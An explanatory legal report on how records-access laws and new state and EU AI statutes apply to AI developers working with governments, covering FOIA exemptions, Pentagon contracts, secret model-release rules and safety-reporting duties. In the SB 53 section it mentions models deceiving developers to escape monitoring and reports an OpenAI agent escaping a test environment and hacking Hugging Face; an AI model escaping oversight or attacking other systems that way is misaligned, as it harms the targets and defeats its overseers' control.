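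Courts have not yet tested much of this. The Justice Department's *Statutes Found to Qualify Under Exemption 3 of the FOIA* (2026) lists the secrecy statutes courts have accepted, and section 4021(i) is not among them. A court would probably accept the provision because it names particular types of information and expressly refers to US FOIA. The proposals behind the four awards of July 2025 should lose this protection by mid-2030, when the models they describe will be long out of date. Exemption 4 could still protect them after that.

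The second statute covers cooperative research agreements (CRADAs), under which a federal laboratory and a private partner contribute staff, facilities or equipment to joint research. Under 15 U.S.C. 3710a(c)(7), the government may never disclose the partner's own business secrets. The laboratory may also keep the results of the joint research secret for up to five years, if they would have counted as business secrets had they come from the partner. Since 2021, agencies have been able to extend this period to 30 years for information that needs longer to reach the market, such as nuclear technology.

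Government scientists' own findings are not information "obtained from a person", so Exemption 4 covers them only where they reveal what the company supplied. If CAISI tested a model under a cooperative research agreement, however, it could withhold its own scores for five years.

It is unclear whether CAISI's testing agreements are memoranda of understanding or cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). The government called the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI memoranda of understanding. CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. NIST describes the 2026 deals as agreements for evaluations and "targeted research". CAISI does use CRADAs, and NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announces one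 with a non-profit that develops privacy software. The testing agreements are most likely memoranda, but outsiders would have to read them to be sure.

A document called a memorandum might still be a cooperative research agreement, which the statute defines as "any agreement" in which a federal laboratory and an outside partner each contribute resources to specified research. The government could argue that a testing memorandum fits this definition. A requester could respond that the statute also requires the laboratory to offer its partner licensing rights over joint inventions, which a short memorandum may not do. The U.S. Code also requires each agency to keep a record of all its cooperative research agreements, so someone could ask NIST for that record and check whether it lists the AI developers.

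### Classification and refusals to confirm

Exemption 1 depends on classification rules in an executive order that President Obama issued in 2009. Officials may classify information only if the government owns or controls it, or if it was produced by or for the government. Its release must also be likely to cause identifiable damage to national security. Officials may not classify information to hide a mistake or avoid embarrassment. They may classify a document after someone has requested it, but only one document at a time and with a senior official taking part. If the White House's framework on model releases was classified only after the request, that rule could decide whether the White House can rely on Exemption 1 to withhold it.

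Judges may read classified documents in private, but they usually accept an agency's explanation if it is plausible. In 2024 a federal trial court held that foreseeable harm is always present when an agency properly relies on the national security exemption, according to training slides from the American Society of Access Professionals (2024). *FOIA Court Case Update* (Heise and Huff, 2026) describes a 2025 case in which the State Department withheld even the names of countries that had scored badly on sharing information, because naming them could damage relations.

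Publicity about a classified project rarely forces an agency to release its records. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2024 that the CIA could withhold a memo about a 1983 nuclear scare even though the State Department had published a version of it with the CIA's approval. An AI company's blog post about its military work would be an even weaker basis for release, because the company cannot disclose information on the agency's behalf. Publicity matters more under Exemption 4, because a company cannot claim to keep private information it has already published.

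Much military AI work falls under these rules. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's inventories of AI systems are secret and that its intelligence bodies may classify some or all of their AI spending. By March 2026 the Pentagon had certified Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok for classified systems.

The Glomar response, in which an agency refuses to say whether it has the requested records, takes its name from the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used in 1974 to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. The cover story was that the businessman Howard Hughes had built it to mine the seabed. A journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the ship's real purpose out of the press, and the agency would neither confirm nor deny that it had any.

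The case most relevant to AI developers is *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. NSA* (2012). In January 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it, and newspapers reported that it had turned to the National Security Agency (NSA) for help. The center asked the NSA for its communications with Google. The NSA refused to confirm or deny that any existed, relying on a 1959 statute that protects information about its activities. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal because confirming or denying that such records existed could reveal which threats concerned the NSA. If an AI developer works with the NSA without announcing it, a requester may never learn that a contract exists.

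### One contract, clause by clause

Suppose the Defense Department signs an other transaction agreement with a developer to build a prototype that summarises intelligence reports. The agreement sets a price, limits on how the department may use the model, and terms for overseeing the work. It also promises to protect anything the developer marks as proprietary. An annex contains test results. None of it is classified. A journalist requests the whole agreement under US FOIA, the developer objects, and the case goes to court.

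The signed copy of the agreement is an agency record, and the five-year protection from disclosure does not cover it, except perhaps for text taken from the developer's proposal. The judge would then consider clause by clause whether Exemption 4 applies.

The department would have to release the total price if it had already announced it, as it did with the $200 million ceilings in July 2025. But a judge would probably let it black out the rates for engineers' time and for use of the model. Those rates are commercial information, and the developer probably negotiates them privately with each large customer. The developer could easily explain the harm of disclosure, since other customers would demand the same discount.

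Suppose the agreement forbids using the model to choose targets without a person's approval. A judge would probably treat this clause as commercial because it is a term of a commercial agreement. It is less clear that the department obtained the clause from the developer if government lawyers wrote it or the two sides drafted it together. Any wording that matches the developer's published usage policy is not confidential. The developer would also struggle to show harm to its business, because a rival gains little from learning what a model may not be used for. *United Technologies* suggests that fear of criticism from customers or staff is not enough. A judge could well order the clause's release.

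The journalist might also want the emails in which the two sides negotiated the limits. The department could claim Exemption 5, which protects internal deliberations. But FOIA Advisor describes a 2024 ruling in which the D.C. Circuit refused to treat an agency's emails with Congress as internal, because each side had its own stake in the legislation under discussion. A company negotiating a contract has an even more obvious stake.

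The annex might include the developer's report on how often the model makes mistakes, along with the results of the department's own tests. The developer's report resembles the drug studies in *Seife*, so a judge would probably let the department withhold whatever the developer has not published. The department's scores did not come from the developer, so Exemption 4 should not cover them unless they would reveal information that did. That exception can be wide. In a 2023 case about Boeing's 737 MAX, the D.C. Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold some of its own comments because they would have revealed what Boeing had submitted. The judge might order release of the overall scores and let the department withhold the details of how the model failed.

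The oversight terms might require quarterly reviews, prompt notice of serious faults and a right for the department to suspend the work. They mostly describe what the government will do, and a competitor could gain little from them. The judge would probably order the release of nearly all of them, apart from the names and phone numbers of junior staff, which the privacy exemption may cover.

If the department classified the annex, the journalist would almost certainly not get the test results, because a list of the model's weaknesses could help an enemy exploit them. The department might also classify the use limits, arguing that they reveal how it plans to fight. The total price and the general oversight terms are the parts most likely to be released.

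### The same contract in Britain, Ireland and Canada

UK FOIA has separate exemptions for information received in confidence (section 41) and for commercial interests (section 43). Section 41 applies only if the authority obtained the information from someone else and releasing it would be a breach of confidence for which that person could sue.

In *Derry City Council v Information Commissioner* (2006), a journalist asked for the terms of a deal between the council's airport and Ryanair. The Information Tribunal held that section 41 did not apply, because the parties to a concluded contract make it together and neither obtains it from the other. The tribunal accepted that section 41 might still cover technical details that one party had supplied and the other had copied into a schedule.

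The council also relied on section 43. The tribunal accepted that release might prejudice the council's own commercial interests, but it would not accept the council's claims of harm to Ryanair without evidence from the airline. It then weighed the public interest and ordered release. A British ministry would therefore need evidence from the developer before it withheld an AI contract under section 43, and it might still have to disclose the contract. US FOIA has no such public-interest test for business secrets.

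In Britain, section 23 exempts any information that came from, or relates to, security bodies such as the intelligence agency GCHQ. The authority does not have to show harm or consider the public interest, and it may refuse to confirm that it holds anything. The AI Security Institute is not one of these bodies, so its own test results come under section 24, which applies only when an exemption is needed to protect national security and requires the authority to weigh the public interest. If GCHQ helped with a test, the results would probably fall under section 23 instead.

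Ireland's law also requires public bodies to weigh the public interest before withholding commercial information. The Supreme Court of Ireland considered how to do this in 2020, after a journalist asked the government for the concession agreement under which the company eNet runs state-owned broadband networks. Justice Marie Baker held that overriding commercial secrecy requires a specific and convincing reason, based on the facts, for releasing the document in question, and that a general belief in openness is not enough. Someone asking for an Irish AI contract would do better to cite a known failure of the system than to say that the public should know how the state uses AI.

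In Canada's leading case, *Merck Frosst Canada Ltd v Canada (Health)* (2012), a drug company tried to stop Health Canada from releasing parts of its application to sell an asthma medicine. The Supreme Court of Canada ruled against the company, holding that a business opposing release must prove that an exemption applies. A business that relies on competitive harm must show that the harm is considerably more than a mere possibility, though it need not be more likely than not. The Court also held that officials' own judgements are generally not information that the company supplied, even when they are about the company's product.

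Under Canada's Access to Information Act, a government institution may not use the business exemptions to withhold the results of product testing that it carried out itself, unless it did the testing for an outside client for a fee. If an AI model counts as a product, the Canadian AI Safety Institute could not withhold scores from its own tests of a model to protect the developer's business. It could still withhold them if release would harm national security.

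## What records requests about AI developers have produced

Few of these exemption arguments about AI have reached a judge, but agencies have answered, ignored or refused many requests. Law Street Media's *FOIAengine*, a column built on a database of US federal requests, counted well over 100 about AI in part of 2025. News organisations sent 36 and non-profits 25. The requests it quotes are mostly about how agencies use AI. Several people, for example, asked the Food and Drug Administration about Elsa, a generative AI tool for its staff. Because the column counts only requests, the evidence about how agencies responded comes mainly from lawsuits and from reporters who published what they received.

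### The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

The most informative release so far came from a lawsuit that The Intercept brought against the Defense Department with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. In September 2026, The Intercept described more than 400 pages of contract papers and later amendments about the July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Many of the pages are heavily redacted.

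In July 2025 CDAO presented the awards as a way to speed up the Pentagon's adoption of AI. Besides the supply of software, all four contracts provide for information sharing between the companies and the Pentagon. The Pentagon may give the companies test datasets for military uses, briefings on its missions and the threats it faces, and its plans for adopting AI. In return, the companies comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies take part in tabletop exercises that simulate a crisis. Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher who studies military AI, told The Intercept that this seemed to be the first explicit account of how closely the developers and the Pentagon work together.

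The provision should also help people who make later requests, because it creates documents that the Pentagon will hold. Each company agreed to carry out "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises" to warn the department about the dangers of coming models. A written forecast in the Pentagon's files may be the closest a US FOIA request can get to what a developer privately expects of its next model, although the department could withhold it as confidential commercial information. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, doubts the value of such forecasts. She says those the companies have offered so far contain little evidence, and that a company reporting on the risks of its own products has a conflict of interest.

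As the project grew, the Pentagon added new deliverables to the contracts. It blacked out their descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality.

The release includes one agreement for work on classified networks, an OpenAI amendment dated 27 February 2026. It lets OpenAI's engineers work alongside military staff, including at combatant commands, the headquarters that run US operations in each part of the world. The Pentagon blacked out all the text under the heading "System Oversight", a redaction that business secrecy alone would hardly justify.

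The documents about Google and xAI contain no oversight section. This is only weak evidence that those companies accepted less oversight, since the Pentagon had not yet handed over their classified-network agreements. Anthropic had refused to sign such an agreement unless it prohibited domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

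OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The Intercept interprets the deal as allowing any use the government considers legal. Readers cannot settle the disagreement from the released pages because so much of the relevant text is missing.

### "Minimal refusal rates"

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* describes a version of OpenAI's agreement, labelled P00003, that lists what the company must deliver. One item is the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", which the document defines as national security models with "minimal refusal rates". This is the most contentious passage in the release, but it may never have been part of the contract.

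A model refuses when it declines a request, usually on safety grounds. The consumer version of ChatGPT will not rank enemy fighters as targets for air strikes. Khlaaf took the clause to mean a model with few or no safeguards. It could also have a narrower meaning, since military planners could do little with a model that declined every question about targets. The document gives no examples of the requests the Pentagon had in mind.

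The Intercept had asked the Pentagon for final, signed documents and no drafts, and none of the papers it received was marked as a draft. When it asked whether P00003 was the final text, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

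Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, then suggested that the document might be a draft. He promised to explain fully how it was released, but later stopped replying. Days afterwards, the Justice Department lawyer said that the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the clause. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the department proposed the wording, OpenAI rejected it, and the department then agreed to remove it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

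These denials are consistent with the lawyer's final position, and they may well be right. But OpenAI and the government both signed a paper on 6 February recording OpenAI's agreement to the contents of P00003, and the public has not seen the text that they were agreeing to. Bliss's answer covers only active contracts, so it would not exclude a clause that a later amendment replaced, although Evans's answer would. The February amendment for classified networks has the same heading about testing Mission Models, but the Pentagon blacked out everything beneath it. On OpenAI's own account, the Pentagon did at least ask for the clause. (The Intercept discloses that it has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.)

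Comparing the Pentagon's copy with the company's would easily resolve the dispute, but US FOIA does not apply to OpenAI, and the company did not give The Intercept the full contract. If P00003 was a draft, the public learned what the Pentagon wanted only because of a mistake.

### The secret rules for releasing models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent Anthropic a directive that led to the worldwide suspension of two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, within ninety minutes. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the bureau relied on an export-control power that nobody had used before to restrict access to an AI model. The bureau then let a limited group of "trusted partners", which it did not name, use Mythos 5, and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

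Protect Democracy sued to obtain the framework that the administration wrote after the directive, not the directive itself. The suspension is part of the background to its case. Its request letters cited a complaint that a company called Legion LegalTech had filed against the government as the source for the ninety-minute deadline. The episode therefore became public largely through the press and lawsuits brought by others.

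The executive order behind the framework allows developers to give the government exclusive access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to others. It also provides for trusted partners to get early access. Protect Democracy said it was not asking for anything classified. It quoted an unnamed White House official who had reportedly said that the material was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

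The government's initial response was quick. By 15 September it had sent Protect Democracy 132 pages. The organisation shared them with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises AI companies. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) wrote that he was astonished by the speed but that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly".

The refusal of 30 October covered all 60 pages then in dispute, but the accompanying index discloses a little about what the government was doing. Bot Mutiny reports that 28 of the 30 records are messages to AI developers, dated between 25 June and 17 September, that identify the trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The framework is dated 31 July, so officials were clearing partners five weeks before the rules were finished. The earliest messages may concern Mythos 5, or the models whose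 distribution OpenAI limited in late June at the government's request.

The government is withholding the messages partly because, it says, the partners' names come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. This reasoning would let the government keep secret its own decision about who may use a model because it chose from a company's list. A judge might ask how much the names of cleared partners reveal about a developer's customers. But the government also claims that the messages are classified and that a 2015 cybersecurity law keeps them secret, and either claim, if valid, would be enough to withhold them.

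Protect Democracy had also asked what legal authority the programme rests on. In response, the government identified a seven-page draft executive order from 24 May, which includes discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, but withheld it under the exemption for internal deliberations and legal advice.

The index lists no participation terms for GOLD EAGLE, the cybersecurity clearinghouse. These terms may not exist in writing, or the search may have missed them. The original letters included a request for the agencies' search terms and the places they had searched, which would help show which is true, but the four categories that the parties agreed on in September do not cover this information. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's claims.

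### Palantir, the NSA and an Air Force laboratory

Requests about other AI suppliers have also tended to produce contracts first. In June 2025 American Oversight, a watchdog group, asked several agencies for their contracts with Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis and AI software to governments. It also requested senior officials' emails with Palantir, the rules on the company's access to personal data, and any written analysis the company had given an agency after examining the agency's records.

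According to American Oversight's *Complaint* (2026), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was the only one of the five defendants to release any records before the group sued on 21 April. The IRS sent 619 redacted pages in February 2026, all in response to the part of the request about contracts. The Department of Homeland Security, its immigration enforcement agency, the Social Security Administration and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had released nothing. An agency can probably find a contract much faster than it can search the email accounts of a dozen officials, which may explain why the contracts came first. It also means that the records most likely to show a company's influence come last.

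On 7 March 2024 the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, sent identical letters to government agencies requesting an inspectors general's report on how the National Security Agency (NSA) uses AI in intercepting communications, the NSA's AI plans, and any government studies of the effects on civil liberties. According to the ACLU's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief* (2024), the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence refused to expedite the request, while the Defense Department's inspector general put it in the expedited queue. None of them had released any records when the ACLU sued seven weeks later.

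Progress after that seems to have been slow. *Parties* (Mealey's, 2025) reported on 19 June that the parties to two lawsuits over AI at the Defense Department and the NSA were still negotiating the requests or had begun to receive documents. If the ACLU's case is one of the two, its request was 15 months old by then.

The Defense Department has also withheld records in bulk. *Journalist Says Government Can’t Defend Withholding FOIA AI Documents* (Mealey's) describes a suit over 5,000 documents that the department accepts are covered by a journalist's request about AI. *DOD Must Explain FOIA Exemption In AI Usage Case, Judge Says* (Mealey's) reports that a judge, in what appears to be the same case, found that the department had not adequately explained its claim to an exemption. The order to explain is a modest win, since the department can try again with a better declaration.

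An agency can also release documents that contain almost no information. The Air Force Research Laboratory paid $109,490 to Ask Sage, a company that provides generative AI services to the military. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test* reports that the laboratory answered a request about the contract with page after page of full redactions. A public procurement record from December 2023 had already listed the price and the title of the purchase, "Generative AI Acquisition Accelerator". The released documents added practically nothing to that record, even though 404 Media describes the work as unclassified.

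Some requesters struggle to find the right office. The journalist Joseph Cox sought the contract papers for a military award to Scale AI, which supplies data and AI tools. The Navy told him that the Office of the Secretary of Defense should have them. That office gave an estimated completion date of 23 April 2025, but the request page, *OSD/JS on Scale AI HQ08452290064*, lists his request as still awaiting a response.

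### How long the first pages took

The table shows how long requesters waited for a first release, or how long they had already waited when they sued. The ordinary limit is 20 working days, or about four weeks.

| Subject of the request | Sent | First release | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for reviewing AI models (four agencies) | 7 August 2026 | By 15 September 2026 | At most 39 days |
| Palantir (Internal Revenue Service) | 18 June 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 253 days |
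| Palantir (Homeland Security, immigration enforcement and Social Security) | 18 June 2025 | None by 21 April 2026 | More than 307 days |
| Palantir (Centers for Disease Control and Prevention) | 2 July 2025, when resubmitted | None by 21 April 2026 | More than 293 days |
| AI at the NSA (three offices) | 7 March 2024 | None by 25 April 2024 | More than 49 days |
| Pentagon agreements with four developers | Not reported | By September 2026 | Unknown |

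Most of these dates come from complaints, and people rarely sue an agency that answers on time, so the table overstates the usual delay. It also leaves out how much each release contained. The quickest response, on the framework, disclosed very little of what Protect Democracy wanted.

Protect Democracy sued 25 days after sending its requests, whereas American Oversight waited ten months. Suing early may have helped, but two cases are too few to show that it did, particularly as the framework was in the news at the time. El-Mallawany, the lawyer who sent Protect Democracy's requests, told the court that in the organisation's experience records often take many months or longer on the ordinary timetable. A complaint against the housing department, the White House budget office and others also alleges delay. The law firm Mintz (2025) reports that these agencies acknowledged requests from June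 and July 2025 about the use of AI in writing regulations, then allegedly missed the legal deadline for providing the records.

### Chat logs and developers' own files

In March 2025 the magazine New Scientist published ChatGPT conversations that it had obtained under UK FOIA from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In them, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. DSIT refused a request for his whole ChatGPT history because it mixed personal and official use, but granted a narrower request for the official conversations.

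This case is an encouraging practical precedent for requesters, but not a legal one. DSIT chose to release the conversations, so no tribunal had to decide whether the department held them or whether OpenAI held a copy on its behalf.

American requesters have begun to ask for the same kind of record. In March 2025 Michael Keller of The New York Times asked the Treasury for every conversation between a named employee from the cost-cutting unit DOGE and any AI system, including products from xAI, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and others. In September 2026 The War Horse, a non-profit news organisation, sued the Defense Department for refusing to disclose how senior military officials use generative AI, according to *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026) by Democracy Defenders Fund, whose lawyers represent the outlet.

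DSIT has published the text of its three memoranda with developers, so people need UK FOIA only for the correspondence and notes around them.

No US court seems to have decided whether files that an AI developer keeps for itself can be agency records. The dispute over the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was about whether the commission was an agency. The Intercept asked the Pentagon for signed contracts, and the ACLU asked for official reports and plans. Protect Democracy's narrowed request covers the framework, its legal basis and what officials told companies. American Oversight asked only for written analyses that Palantir had given to the agencies. All four requesters could therefore sue without having to prove that an agency controlled documents on a company's servers.

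None of these requests has produced a developer's internal safety tests, incident logs or staff discussions of a model's dangers, partly because nobody in these cases asked for them. The cases therefore don't show that a court would refuse to order their release. Published cases are also a skewed sample, since most come from news organisations and campaign groups with lawyers, and nearly all are American. Someone who received a useful safety report from an agency without a dispute might never appear in them.

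A suit over officials' chat logs could be the first to raise the issue if the only copy is on the vendor's servers. The War Horse's case would not raise it if the Pentagon keeps the logs on its own systems, because the only dispute would then be about exemptions.

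## Developers' own reporting duties when the government is a customer

Three new laws, in California, New York and the European Union, require developers to report on the safety tests and incidents that records requests have not yet uncovered. Each law makes developers publish some documents and send others to officials. A government contract does not fully exempt a developer from any of these laws, but all three contain provisions that can excuse a developer from reporting on particular government work.

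### What California's SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer has to publish a safety framework on its website that describes how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, how it reduces that risk, and how it protects its model weights from theft. The framework also covers models the company uses only internally. If the company materially changes the framework, it has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

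A developer must also publish a transparency report whenever it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk.

Other information goes only to officials. Large developers send the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the office within 15 days. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

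SB 53 exempts these summaries and incident reports, as well as whistleblower reports, from the California Public Records Act. From January 2027, the public will get an annual report that combines the incidents and leaves out names. The state constitution protects access to officials' papers, so the legislature had to justify the exemption. It found that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a report on a recent incident but a weaker one years later, and the exemption has no time limit.

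However, the exemption applies only to California's records law. SB 53 lets the state pass incident reports to the federal government, and a copy that reaches a federal agency becomes an agency record under US FOIA. Exemption 3 would not protect it, because that exemption covers only records that a federal statute keeps confidential. To withhold it, the agency would have to rely on another exemption, most likely the one for confidential business information.

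The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most kinds involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring and this materially increases catastrophic risk. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. It is not obvious that this met the definition. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has since sued OpenAI, accusing it of creating a public nuisance and making deceptive promises about safety. Laws against deception cover what a company tells the public about its models, regardless of who its customers are.

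### The federal-contract clause

Under section 5(d), SB 53 does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. The Act doesn't define "strictly", and no court seems to have interpreted the clause. The natural reading is that a strict conflict exists only if the developer cannot obey both the contract and the Act. On that reading, a contract with no terms on publication would not release the developer from any of the Act's duties, and one that banned publication of a single test report would affect only that report.

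The clause covers only federal contracts to which the developer itself is a party. It doesn't cover contracts with state agencies or foreign ministries, or the developer's deal with a cloud provider that resells the model to the Pentagon. It probably doesn't cover a nonbinding memorandum of understanding either.

The weakness of section 5(d) is that the two parties choose the terms. If the Pentagon and a developer agreed that the developer would publish nothing about a model it built for the department, they would suspend a duty that California created for the public's benefit. The public might never see the agreement, and SB 53 does not require the developer to announce that it is relying on one.

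SB 53 lets developers remove material from published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must tell readers what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so a developer need not assess what might happen if the military lawfully used its model in an attack. But a developer that lost control of a military model would still have to report it to the state if someone was injured, because that part of the definition of a reportable incident doesn't use that term.

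The second definition, of "deploy", excludes giving a model to someone mainly to develop or evaluate it. A developer that gives CAISI early access therefore doesn't owe a transparency report at that stage. A developer could also argue that a Pentagon prototype is still in development, though that argument would weaken once officers used it for real work.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The text is in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports the Act requires as identical to California's.

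Incident reports are due within 72 hours and go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Act exempts these reports and the summaries of internal risk from FOIL, the state's records law. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange the confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. Whether the public could see a state's copy would then depend on that state's records law.

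New York also requires large developers to register. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported in November that registration had opened. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it, while a developer listed on a stock exchange need only name owners of 50 per cent or more. The Act does not exempt these ownership statements from FOIL, so a requester can ask for them. If the US government took 5 per cent of OpenAI while it was still private, the stake should appear in the company's statement. OpenAI might object that the Act's definition of a "person" covers only non-governmental bodies, but the duty extends to "persons or entities", and the Act doesn't define an entity.

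The RAISE Act has no equivalent of California's section 5(d). A developer can redact a document to protect national security or to comply with federal law, but a contractual promise of secrecy is not in itself a ground for withholding information. Like California's law, the Act excludes lawful federal activity. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, and it exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium that FOIL may not cover either.

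### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has applied to new general-purpose models since August 2025. The main document that every provider must publish is a summary of the content it used to train the model. Providers also write technical documentation about training and testing, but they give it to the European Commission's AI Office or national authorities only on request. (Providers of most open-source models don't have to write this documentation.)

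The Act sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. Companies that sign a voluntary code of practice also agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

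Unlike the two American laws, the AI Act does not exempt incident reports from the general law on access to documents. It requires officials to protect trade secrets and security interests, but anyone in the EU can still ask the Commission for a report under a 2001 regulation. The Commission can withhold the report to protect a company's commercial interests, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The regulation covers only documents that an institution holds, so a requester could not obtain technical documentation that the AI Office had never collected.

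Article 2(3) of the Act excludes AI systems "where and in so far" as people sell or use them exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whether a ministry or a company does so. Policing is not one of these purposes, so the Act still covers software for the police. It also covers a product that a company sells to both armies and civilian customers, but not the army's own use of that product.

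The exclusion refers to AI systems, meaning finished products, and not to the models they are built on. The scientific research exclusion in the same article covers "AI systems or AI models", so the drafters evidently could have included models here too. If Mistral adapted a chat tool solely for the French armed forces, the Act would not cover the tool. It would still cover the underlying general-purpose model as long as Mistral also sold that model to businesses, and Mistral would have to keep the model's training summary public.

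It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a company trained for one defence ministry and sold to nobody else. The wording alone might cover it. But the ministry could argue that the Act expressly leaves national security to the member states, and that a model made for a single military customer never entered the ordinary market. Both arguments are good, and the Commission seems very unlikely to demand the documentation over a government's objection.

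### State control of federal contractors

Even where a state law has no exception for federal work, the US Constitution may provide one. Under a rule called intergovernmental immunity, states may not regulate the federal government directly or discriminate against it or the people it deals with.

In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the US Supreme Court unanimously struck down a Washington State law because it discriminated against federal contractors. The law made it easier for workers at Hanford, a former plutonium site, to claim compensation for illnesses, but it covered only people who worked there for the federal government, mostly through contractors. This exposed federal contractors to costs that other employers did not face. Congress had allowed states to apply their compensation laws to federal sites, but it had not clearly allowed them to single those sites out.

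In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held by eight votes to three that California's ban on private detention centres was probably unconstitutional because it would override the federal immigration agency's decision about how to do its work. The agency relied on these centres to hold people in the state. In 2025 the Third Circuit struck down a similar New Jersey law in a case brought by CoreCivic, another prison company.

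Contractors still have to obey ordinary state laws. GEO also ran a detention centre in Tacoma, Washington, where it paid detainees a dollar a day for cleaning and cooking. In *Nwauzor v. GEO Group* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that the state's minimum wage applied to the detainees, even though this might raise the federal government's costs. In *United States v. California* (2019), the same court allowed most of the inspections that a state law required in immigration detention centres, which resembled those in other jails. It objected to a review of how immigration officers had arrested and transferred people, because that burden fell only on federal detention.

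SB 53 and the RAISE Act should mostly pass these tests. They apply to every developer above a certain size, whether or not it has federal contracts, and they regulate what a company publishes without controlling which model the Pentagon buys. A state law that required only military contractors to publish safety reports would look much more like the Hanford law.

New York's registration rule is more vulnerable because it bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current filing. In *Leslie Miller, Inc. v. Arkansas* (1956), the Supreme Court held that Arkansas could not require a state licence from a builder working on an Air Force base, since choosing a suitable builder was up to the federal government. New York could reply that its rule requires only a form and a fee and does not judge whether a developer is fit for the work.

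The federal government might also cite *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), in which the Supreme Court limited state lawsuits over the design of military equipment when the government had approved precise specifications. The decision depends on a significant conflict between state law and federal policy, which a duty to publish a summary with national-security material removed is unlikely to create. A court would more likely leave both state laws in place and block a particular demand, such as one for details of a classified model.

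### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

The Trump administration has tried to weaken state AI laws for all developers, not just federal contractors. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main steps. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and put some broadband funding at risk for states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides some state AI rules where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

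None of these measures is a statute, and by late November none seemed to have led a court to set aside a state AI law. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a weaker one before any judge ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Constantin's *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban* (2026) reports that the department also supported xAI's challenge to a Minnesota law against software that makes fake nude images. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that on 4 September the judge refused to suspend that law, mainly because xAI had waited too long to sue, and that xAI appealed.

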